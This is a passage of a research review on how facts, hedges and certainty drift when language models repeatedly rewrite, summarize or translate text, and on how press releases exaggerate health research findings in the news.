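A language-model judge rated this change from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The standard deviation at the end was 1.88, close to the largest possible for that average on a five-point scale. Most of the final texts must therefore have scored near 1 or 5 rather than near the average. Some chains apparently kept the original presentation while others replaced it.

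How well an argument survived also depended on what appeared beside it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and another about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text contained two strong arguments (ones that come readily to mind and persuade people) and two weaker but valid ones. They tracked eight key terms for each argument.

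When all four arguments were in the same text, the strong ones kept 25% of their terms and the weak ones 14%. The gap was small or absent when each argument went through a chain alone. The environmental argument for denser housing, for instance, kept 34% of its terms alone and 14% with the other three. Overall, arguments for the proposals kept 19% of their terms and arguments against them kept 20%.

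An orchestrator that merges reports from several subagents creates similar competition. The merged report could omit a limitation that one subagent stated clearly, because it competes with a dozen striking findings. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment compared arguments, not caveats.

The last set of chains started from social media posts about a change of job. Five versions, ranging from flat to ecstatic, all became calmer. They ended closer together but still ranged from 1.06 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. The version that started second most intense ended up calmer than the one that started second calmest.

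Other versions expressed a particular emotion. Anger, anxiety and joy were still the main emotion in at least 89% of texts after 100 hops, while disgust survived in only 4%. The single call that then asked the model to share the text with a human reader changed the anxious texts far more than the 100 hops had. It cut the share that were still mainly anxious from 96% to 27%, and most of the others became hopeful.

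### What human readers learned

For each kind of text, about 200 people recruited online read either the originals or versions from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library article answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the end-of-chain version. Most of those readers knew the project's cost (78%) and how many residents supported it (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or who had voted against it (1%).

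These answers don't follow the table of half-lives closely. Quantities were among the most durable kinds of detail, but hardly anyone learned the number of jobs. Percentages were fragile, but most readers knew that 62% of residents were in favor. Averages over a category evidently hide large differences, or else participants read an unusual version. A detail's importance to the story may matter as much as its type.

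People rated the information in the transmitted article as less sufficient than the original's, at 2.86 out of 7 against 3.49, but their support for the project did not differ significantly. They may have noticed the missing information because of the article's length, since 50 words is very short for a news article. Readers would not have that clue if a chain dropped the same details but kept the length constant.

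Readers also found the transmitted debates less balanced. For the text about the university speaker, readers' agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Support for inviting the speaker hardly changed, but people were less confident in their position. The transmitted posts about a new job seemed less genuine than the originals. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that transmission made texts more credible to readers, but that result comes from separate texts about artificial sweeteners, which had become more alike in how certain they sounded.

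### Attractors in older models

Perez and colleagues had earlier run chains of 50 hops with six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini. They started from 20 human-written texts and gave agents one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. At each hop, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

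To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

If $s$ is between 0 and 1, the attractor's position is $I/(1-s)$ and its strength is $1-s$. Suppose that texts of 1,000 characters end at 700 and texts of 200 characters end at 300. Then $s$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 200, so the attractor is at 400 characters and has a strength of 0.5. A text that starts with 400 characters stays at that length, and the other texts move halfway toward it.

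The researchers found an attractor in this sense for every combination of model, task and property. But strength measures only how far the chain has erased the influence of the starting values. If the final lengths were scattered at random, with no relation to the initial ones, $s$ would be 0 and the attractor would have full strength, even though the texts had not converged on a similar length. A straight line can also miss the pattern. With two of the Llama models, positivity settled into two separate clusters, and a single attractor could easily fall between them, where there are few texts.

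Attractors were consistently strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the starting text lost more of its influence when the instruction allowed more freedom. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly dropped to nearly zero. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B, so the shrinkage to 50 words in the library chains should not be expected of every model and instruction.

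Perez and colleagues also found that results after one hop can be a poor guide to results after many. When the models were asked to take inspiration from the text they received, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first hop, but after nine hops Llama's were much less toxic. For the same reason, results at the end of a long chain may not predict those of a short one.

### Translation loops

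None of those four properties shows whether the facts are right. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) checked facts in chains that translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They mainly used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on extracts of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Each time a text returned to English, another model split it into factual units and checked them against the original. This method detects additions and alterations but not omissions, so a translation that left out half the story could still get a perfect score.

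On news articles, both models lost accuracy roughly five times as fast when translating through Thai as when translating through French. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less Thai than French in training.

One article originally said that a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two loops through Thai, the translation had added a qualification, making the car worth "up to £50,000". By the tenth loop, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a rock came loose from it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Unlike the library article, this one kept much of its length while its facts changed. The last version gave no sign that a lorry or a driver had been involved.

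Using two models in one chain had mixed results. Alternating randomly between Llama and Mistral was slightly worse than using either alone when the text passed through French. When it passed through Thai, alternating was better than using Mistral alone but worse than using Llama alone. Adding a third, slightly larger model, Gemma 2 9B, slowed the loss in loops that passed through both languages. These comparisons suggest that the quality of the individual models matters at least as much as their variety.

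Chains that passed through several languages lost accuracy even faster. With four languages between one English version and the next, only about 5% of the factual units were correct after ten loops, and 4% after 100, so accuracy leveled off here too, but near zero. When the models rephrased the text in English instead of translating it, accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly leveled off after 100 hops.

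Two settings reduced the damage in translation through French. One was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. With temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two loops and then held steady, whereas at 1.0 it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output for the same input. Once a round trip reproduces the text it started with, the chance of that text surviving another loop rises to almost 100%. The library chains ran at a temperature of 1, which left each agent freer to vary the text.

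The other setting was the prompt, and accuracy held up better when it told the model to preserve the meaning and not to add, omit or change any details. Mohamed and colleagues tested each setting on only 30 articles and one small model, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to current systems.

### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tests the instruction more directly. It argues that many prompts in experiments that use language models to simulate human societies build in the result that researchers then report. One of its cases is a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which the prompt told agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible".

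The replication used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 starting texts and 15 agents per chain, with 100 chains for each instruction. Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the original message fell significantly faster. Chains in a third group, whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from those with no accuracy instruction ($p = 0.079$), though the p-value is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to show that the two were equivalent.

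*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the request for accuracy as a flaw because it hides how messages would change without it, which matters if the agents are meant to represent people spreading rumors. For someone building a pipeline, the same result can be encouraging, since a few words in the prompt slowed the loss. The paper also criticizes Perez and colleagues for using agents that paraphrase without memory. This objection is stronger against conclusions about people than against conclusions about software, where an agent often starts with only the message it receives.

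Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction asked for the important parts without mentioning accuracy or completeness, so their chains may lose more than a carefully instructed system would. But a subagent that has to write a short summary can't follow an instruction to leave nothing out. The replication also measured only the similarity of embeddings, and Kwon's tests of stored memories showed that a common hedge can have little effect on that similarity. A prompt that asks for accuracy might preserve the topic and the main facts while hedges such as "may" still disappear.

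### From 100 identical hops to a short pipeline

A working pipeline, such as Anthropic's research system, might have two to five handoffs, each with a different purpose. Even Cao and Dou's experimental chains had only five stages. The state of a text at hop 100 has little direct bearing on such systems, where text may never reach the plateau.

The early losses are more relevant because they happen within a pipeline's usual length. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges make up 12 of the 26 details in the library article, and all of these categories had half-lives of three hops or less. An average chain had therefore lost about six or more of those details by the third hop. The early losses are mostly of material a reader would need to judge the evidence, while the name of the city and the cost of the project survive.

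Even this estimate assumes that each agent gets the same instruction. In a real pipeline, one agent might extract findings, another compare them and a third write for a customer. The sudden change in the anxious posts shows how much a single new instruction can matter. Changing the task could also help, for instance by having one agent check each figure against the source. Repeating the same call many times can't reveal either effect.

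All of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains used the same model. They expect convergence, compression and selective survival to appear in other models with similar training, but did not test this. The older studies give some reason to expect losses in general, but also show that the direction and speed of change can differ between models.

The small number of starting texts is an equally serious limit. Running the library chain 100 times gives a precise estimate of what happens to that article, but doesn't show what would happen to a medical abstract or a legal opinion. A developer who wanted to know what a particular pipeline loses would learn more by sending 100 different documents through it once each.

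## Whether claims grow more certain as models rewrite them

Dropping a hedge makes a claim sound firmer, so a chain of models that keeps dropping hedges should produce texts that sound increasingly certain. But a model can also tone a claim down, for instance by deleting "undeniably". If models do both, tentative claims may become firmer and emphatic ones softer until they settle at a middle level of certainty.

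Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the loss of hedges from their library article as certainty inflation. But when they studied certainty directly in a separate set of chains, tentative texts became more certain and confident texts became less so. Three other groups have found mainly inflation.

### One rewrite of one sentence

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 sentences stating findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models either paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as a New York Times journalist would, and either paraphrased the X-ray sentences or put them into simpler language. A classifier had rated half of the X-ray sentences as certain and half as uncertain. The table gives the share of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than their source.

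| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Rewriting in news style changed certainty the most, especially with Claude and Gemini, which adopted science journalists' openings ("Scientists have") and verbs ("discovered"). GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the paper's voice ("We find") and changed certainty less. Journalistic habits can't fully explain the changes, because every model also changed the certainty of more than a third of the findings when simply paraphrasing. The same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the news texts people had written about these findings, although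 those writers had different information and aims.

X-ray sentences changed less often. The researchers suggest that a model falls back on familiar wording for general scientific claims because its training data contained many of them, whereas a sentence about one patient would not have appeared there. They did not test this explanation.

Larger models preserved certainty better in some cases. In news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version. On paraphrased X-ray sentences, Opus and Haiku performed almost equally.

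Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, including 500 research abstracts that the models paraphrased or summarized in one sentence. Between 15% and 25% of the claims that the judge could match had changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. A one-sentence summary of an abstract is close to what a subagent sends its orchestrator, so these figures are the most relevant for agent systems. However, humans have not yet validated the method for whole documents, and the figures leave out every claim that the summary dropped.

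### Which way the changes go

In the scientific tasks, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. In the X-ray tasks, increases outnumbered decreases for every model except Llama, which made about six increases for every ten decreases.

The larger GPT models fit this pattern less well. In news style, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of findings, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in 31%. Asking the models to preserve the degree of certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty still changed in around 40% of rewrites.

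The judge may account for part of the apparent increase in certainty. Its false alarms in the validation test (9 increases and 4 decreases per 100 pairs) show about the same imbalance as its results for the models. Some of those pairs may really have differed in certainty, since a language model wrote them. Still, the X-ray results for GPT-5.4 nano, where the judge rated about 14% of sentences more certain and 5% less certain, are not far from what it might report if nothing had changed.

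Two checks suggest that the tendency toward greater certainty in the scientific tasks is real. When the researchers counted only news rewrites that were "clearly" more or less certain, four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many increases as decreases. An older classifier, which detects decreases in certainty well but misses most increases, also found more increases than decreases in four models' scientific paraphrases. For Claude Haiku, it found increases in 20.7% and decreases in 10.6%.

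### Five rewrites in a row

Each model paraphrased its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite, and the share of changed texts then leveled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that became more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat, at under 15% for every model but Llama.

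In one of these chains, the description of tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". The first change is so small that a reviewer comparing neighboring versions would probably accept it.

Belem and colleagues point out that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific ones, so later rewrites had more hedging to weaken. Part of that difference arose because the researchers deliberately included many uncertain X-ray sentences. A random sample of X-ray sentences might show less accumulation.

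### Possible diagnoses made definite

Du and colleagues found a similar result for longer medical texts in their clinical benchmark. They asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. With a basic prompt, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and made roughly two in five of the statements definite.

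In a second, guarded prompt, the researchers told the models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. Distortion persisted, and they conclude that such an instruction is not enough to prevent it.

When asked directly to classify expressions of uncertainty, the models were moderately accurate and had trouble telling neighboring levels apart. That could explain why "possible" sometimes becomes "probable", but it hardly explains why a possible claim becomes definite.

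The benchmark is less informative about whether models tone down firm claims. Its five levels include diagnoses that a doctor has definitely excluded, but not ones a doctor has definitely made. It would therefore not count an error if a summary weakened "the patient has pneumonia" to "the patient may have pneumonia".

### Broader conclusions in research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee studied the scope of conclusions, which is related to certainty but distinct from it. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped the quantifier, used the present tense or recommended an action.

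Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in a model's summary as in the original abstract. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) They were nine times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Ratios of odds can make a difference seem larger than the underlying counts do. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them.

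The researchers also had summaries of the full articles by human experts, from NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so it is possible to shorten a clinical paper without widening its conclusions.

One prompt asked the models to avoid inaccuracies, and it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of about 1.9 compared with a simple request for a summary. ChatGPT-4o's count for the medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80. A request for accuracy helped in the replicated telephone game, but that experiment measured only similarity to the original message, so the two results are compatible. "Parental warmth is protective" contains no wrong name or number, so a model asked to avoid inaccuracies may not narrow it. That would explain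 a lack of improvement, but it is unclear why the conclusions became broader.

The results show that the problem can be severe and varies widely between models. But the newest models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in current ones.

### Ten versions of one text

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about whether replacing sugar with artificial sweeteners helps people manage their weight. The most hedged version called the connection "speculative", and the most assertive called it "mathematical fact". Each of the ten went through 100 chains of 100 hops, with the same model and instruction as the library article. The researchers scored assertiveness from 0 to 10 at the start and at every tenth hop.

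The starting texts scored from 2.4 to 7.2, a range of 4.81 points. By hop 100, the range of the ten averages had shrunk to 0.60, centered on about 4.4. The four most hedged versions had risen by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive had fallen by 1.29 to 2.60. The texts that started out assertive still scored slightly higher on average (4.54) than the hedged ones (4.29).

Highly assertive texts moved an average of 2.27 points, compared with 1.70 for highly hedged ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than underclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts had further to go, since the most assertive text started 2.8 points above 4.4 and the most hedged started 2.0 below it.

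The narrow final range is also a range of averages over 100 chains. The reported effect size suggests that scores for individual chains had a standard deviation of roughly half a point, so some texts must have ended near 3.5 and others near 5.5.

All ten versions concern the same claim, so the experiment can't show whether the model defaults to this level of assertiveness in general or only when writing about sweeteners. A chain about smoking and lung cancer might settle at a more assertive level. The versions also differ in content, although the researchers meant to keep it constant. The most assertive one adds that sweeteners have removed the need for sugar entirely, and dropping that claim would lower the score even if the rest stayed the same.

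Each text got its own score, an approach that Belem and colleagues rejected because it missed subtle differences. These scores clearly separated the starting texts, but they could make the final texts look more alike than they are. The first measurement after the start was at hop 10, so the results don't show how far certainty moves in a pipeline of two or three handoffs.

### Whether both descriptions can be true

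Inflation and convergence could come from the same process. Suppose that a model has a default level of certainty $m$, and that each rewrite moves a text part of the way toward it. If the source has certainty $c_0$, the change is

$$\delta = \lambda\,(m-c_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Texts below $m$ become more certain, and texts above it less. With $m$ at 4.4 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, a text at 3 would rise to 3.7 and a text at 6 would fall to 5.2.

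If most sources start below the default level of certainty, $m$, most changes will be increases, and researchers who count them will report inflation. For there to be two increases for every decrease, two-thirds of the texts that change would have to start below $m$. This is a hypothesis that existing results only partly fit.

The sweetener texts give some reason to think that ordinary scientific prose starts low on the certainty scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara's fourth version, which they label "moderate", says that studies "indicate" an effect that "typically" occurs, wording that would be normal in an abstract. Yet this version and the three more hedged ones all scored 4.1 or less, below the level at which the chains settled. The texts well above that level use expressions such as "irrefutable fact", which few researchers would put in a paper. On this scale, "Drug X may reduce relapse" would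 probably rise as models rewrote it, and a sample of real findings would contain few sentences emphatic enough to fall.

Belem and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they ranked their source sentences by certainty. In the scientific tasks, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain quarter and lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most certain quarter. The hypothesis predicts both changes. Some of this is unavoidable, since a sentence that already sounds completely certain can't be made to sound more certain. But the two groups were the same size, so this limit alone doesn't explain why increases were more common. A default level of certainty above that of the typical source sentence would explain it.

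Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. Claude Haiku and Gemini raised the certainty of about 20% of the most certain scientific findings, which should have stayed level or fallen. The judge's false alarms could account for some of these cases, though probably not all. Llama also mostly lowered the certainty of the X-ray sentences, while the other models mostly raised it. All the models rewrote the same sentences, so starting levels can't explain the difference, and the explanation would require each model to have its own default level of certainty.

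Peters and Chin-Yee's counts allow a similar comparison for scope. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals. The table shows how many summaries of each group had generalized conclusions. The general science figures are the total minus the medical count, assuming both counts cover the same set of summaries.

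| Text | Medical | General science |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step prompt | 37 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy prompt | 46 | 93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step prompt | 50 | 83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy prompt | 56 | 95 |

Nearly all of the widening happened in the medical group, where most conclusions were already narrow. In the other group, only 12 abstracts had conclusions that could still be widened, so the increase would be small under either description. The decreases under the step-by-step prompt are more interesting, because a model that only widened conclusions would not produce them, but they are small and could be due to chance.

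A regression could test the hypothesis properly. It would predict the certainty of a rewrite, $c_1$, from the certainty of its source:

$$c_1 = I + s\,c_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the line's prediction. Perez and colleagues used the same straight line to find attractors for length and toxicity, and it puts the default at $I/(1-s)$.

- If rewriting simply inflates claims, $s$ should be close to 1 and $I$ above zero, so that all texts rise by about the same amount.
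- If certainty converges, $s$ should be clearly below 1, and the default should lie within the range of the sources, with texts above it falling.
- If the hypothesis is right, $s$ should also be below 1, and most naturally occurring sources should lie below the default.

The test needs sources on many topics, including some that are more emphatic than the expected default. It also needs a separate line for each model and task. Sources and rewrites have to be scored on one scale, which would take a modest extension of existing work. Belem and colleagues ranked their sources with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each text from how often it wins comparisons with others. Adding the rewrites to the same comparisons would put both on one scale.

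Measurement error could push $s$ below 1 and look like convergence. If a judge happens to overrate a source's certainty, the rewrite will tend to score lower even when the certainty is unchanged. Underrated sources will seem to rise for the same reason. If a second judge scored the sources independently, the error could be estimated and corrected. The same problem could affect the comparison between the most and least certain quarters, because one judge both ranked the sources and compared them with their rewrites.

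### When strong and weak evidence sound alike

Convergence can remove a poor description of the evidence, such as "irrefutable fact" in the sweetener example, but it also makes claims harder to compare. Suppose drug X has one preprint with 40 patients, and drug Y has twenty large trials. One subagent writes that X "may reduce relapse", and another writes that Y "clearly reduces relapse". If later rewrites turn both into "appears to reduce relapse", the orchestrator can no longer use the wording to identify which drug has the better evidence.

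Uniform inflation would be easier to correct for. Both drugs would sound more effective than they should, but Y would still sound better supported than X, and a reader who knew about the bias could discount every claim by the same amount. If rewriting makes the two drugs sound equally well supported, discounting both claims equally can't recover the difference.

In the sweetener chains, the five more assertive versions initially scored 3.06 points higher on average than the five more hedged ones, but by hop 100 the gap had shrunk to 0.25. If the final scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who picked one final text from each group and guessed that the higher-scoring one came from the more assertive group would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

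Monitoring the average certainty of a system's output could miss this convergence. If a batch contains as many emphatic claims as tentative ones, the drop in certainty among the emphatic claims offsets the rise among the tentative ones, so the average stays the same while the differences between claims disappear.

Readers don't seem to mind the change. About 200 people read one hedged and one assertive text about sweeteners, either in the original versions or as they were at the end of a chain. They rated the credibility of the hedged original at 3.78 out of 7 and the assertive original at 3.42. The transmitted versions were rated higher and closer together, at 4.42 and 4.31. Readers also found the level of confidence more appropriate in both transmitted texts, although the evidence had not changed. The ratings may have improved partly because the transmitted versions lost the strange wording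 of the originals, which were written to be extreme.

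## Exaggeration from research paper to press release to news

People also change the strength of claims when they pass them on, and health news is the best-studied example. Scientists publish a paper, a press office at their university or the journal summarizes it in a press release, and journalists write stories that rely heavily on the release. Researchers can compare the three texts to see at which of the two steps a claim changed.

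Their studies mostly count three kinds of exaggeration:

- **Causal claims from correlational data.** A study finds higher cancer rates among people who drink more wine, and the press release says that wine increases the risk of cancer. Wine drinkers may differ from other people in some other way that explains the result.
- **Claims about people from non-human research.** An experiment on stressed rodents becomes a statement about pregnant women. Studies of cells and computer simulations count here too.
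- **Advice that goes further than the paper's.** A paper suggests that doctors consider a treatment, and a news story tells readers to ask for it.

### University press releases in 2011

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Coding each set of texts took three to four hours.

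For causal claims, the coders used a seven-point scale. The two lowest points were for texts that made no statement about a relationship or said there was none. The other five, from weakest to strongest, were:

1. Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates.
2. Drinking wine is linked to cancer risk.
3. Drinking wine might increase cancer risk.
4. Drinking wine can increase cancer risk.
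5. Drinking wine increases cancer risk.

The coders compared the main claim in the headline and first two sentences of a release or story with the claims in the paper's abstract and discussion. Any claim higher on the scale than the paper's counted as exaggeration, even a move from "linked to" to "might increase". They coded advice and claims about people on similar but shorter scales.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
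|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claims about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Applying these percentages to the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release that was already exaggerated. Some of these stories would have been exaggerated even if the release had been accurate, because 18% of stories were exaggerated when the release was not. If the rate had been 18% for all stories, the number with exaggerated causal claims would have fallen by a little over half.

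The study measures exaggeration against the paper, so it can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. Sumner and colleagues cite a study by Yavchitz and colleagues (2012), which looked for spin, or misleadingly positive presentation, in reports of randomized trials. In that study, only 4 of 41 news stories contained spin that was absent from the paper's abstract. Most of the exaggeration beyond the paper therefore first appears in the press release, but some claims may already be too strong in the paper.

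Scientists share responsibility for this exaggeration with press officers, because they usually help to draft a university's press release and approve it before it goes out. In a small survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

### Why the association does not prove cause

A press release and a news story might both exaggerate a paper's findings because those findings are easy to overstate. If a paper reports a striking correlation between chocolate and heart disease, for example, a press officer and a journalist could each turn it into a causal claim, even if the journalist never read the release.

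The releases probably influence the news stories, since other research shows that journalists depend on them, and the stories in this sample shared quotations and facts with them. But this doesn't establish how much of the exaggeration the releases cause.

Two later studies used almost the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 newer releases from the same 20 universities. The results for causal claims were very similar in both.

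| Press releases | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

The agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. If press officers and journalists are both inclined to exaggerate certain kinds of papers, the same pattern will appear in every sample.

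The result for advice held up less well. In the newer university sample, stories exaggerated advice less often when the release did (49%) than when it did not (60%), but the difference was not significant. Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice may explain this. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

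News stories still repeated the claims about people that press releases made, but fewer releases made them. The share of releases that exaggerated in this way fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014–15. Researchers and press officers had said that they left out the animals partly to avoid drawing attention to animal research facilities. Many British universities had since promised to mention animal research in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the fall, though their main evidence is the timing. If they are right, much of this exaggeration came from secrecy about animal research and had little to do with making the findings sound important.

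### A randomized trial of press releases

A trial can separate the effect of a release from the effect of the paper, because chance decides which releases the researchers try to change. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, carried one out with nine British press offices and 312 releases. The offices sent in their drafts shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

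- In the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. Findings from observational studies got words such as "may" or "associated", while experiments could keep direct causal claims.
- In another, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. For an observational study, this was an explicit caveat.
- Some drafts got both suggestions.
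- The control group got only a change of synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press offices were free to reject any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group the releases belonged to.

The differences between the groups as randomized were small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims, compared with 52% otherwise. This increase was statistically significant but came entirely from the group that got both suggestions. The stories' main claims matched the evidence at similar rates (62% and 60%). Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

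The differences were much larger when the researchers grouped the releases by what they actually said.

| What the news story contained | When the release had it | When the release lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

This second comparison loses the benefit of randomization, since cautious press offices may also choose different papers or deal with different journalists. In the first comparison, the groups ended up with similar releases because many drafts were already cautious and press offices rejected some suggestions. In the final releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were cautious with the intervention and 70% without it. Even if a cautious release headline had the effect that the second comparison suggests for such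 studies (33 percentage points), this six-point gap would change the share of cautious news headlines by only about two points. The weak result is therefore little evidence either way on whether cautious releases make news headlines more cautious.

The figures for caveats are easier to interpret. Journalists wrote an explicit caveat about cause and effect almost only when the release contained one, so they were probably getting it from the release. But even when the release had a caveat, four out of five stories left it out. In the earlier university and journal releases, which Sumner and colleagues combined for their 2016 analysis, causal caveats reached 46% of stories, though some were less explicit than the trial's and some came in quotations. In both datasets, a caveat was much less likely to reach the news than an exaggerated causal claim, which did so about 80% of the time.

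### Whether caution costs coverage

Only 14% of the older press releases about correlational research included caveats about their causal claims. Sumner and colleagues suspect that press officers and scientists leave them out because they expect caveats to put journalists off.

In the combined data, 63% of releases with a causal caveat got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. This doesn't show that caveats attract journalists, because press offices may have added them only when they already expected a lot of interest.

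The trial found no clear loss of news coverage either. When Adams and colleagues suggested a statement about cause and effect, 53% of releases got coverage, compared with 56% when they did not. The difference was not significant, but this test could have missed a moderate drop, because only 40% of the releases in the first group ended up with such a statement and 17% of the others had one too. When the releases were grouped by what they actually contained, 66% of those with a statement got coverage, compared with 52% of those without.

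In an experiment by Bott and colleagues (2019), trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices. They most often cited the topic's appeal and the size of the audience as their reasons. The trainees didn't face the competition of a newsroom, but this result makes it less likely that a hidden difference between papers explains the other studies' results.

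It is less certain whether exaggeration gains coverage. None of the British studies found a significant overall benefit. For each kind of exaggeration, exaggerated releases in the 2011 university sample got coverage about seven percentage points more often, but the samples were too small to distinguish this from no effect. A Dutch study by Schat and colleagues (2018), described by Bratton and colleagues, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. The Netherlands may differ from Britain, or the British studies may have missed a modest benefit.

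A belief that exaggeration helps could influence what people write even if it is false. Sumner and colleagues blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. Their 2016 results partly fit this explanation, because journals exaggerated less than universities and probably compete less for attention. But the researchers also warn that much of the change may be unintentional. Someone who wants a short, direct sentence can easily change "is associated with" to "boosts".

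These habits can change. Many drafts in the trial were more cautious than the same offices' releases from 2014 and 2015, even before the researchers suggested any changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar improvement after the 2014 study appeared, but because it compares releases over time, something other than that study could have caused the improvement.

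### Papers and news compared by computer

The press-release studies count only claims that are stronger than the paper's, so they can show how often news exaggerates, but not whether it is more certain than the research on average. Computational studies can detect both stronger and weaker claims by matching a finding in a paper with the sentence that reports it.

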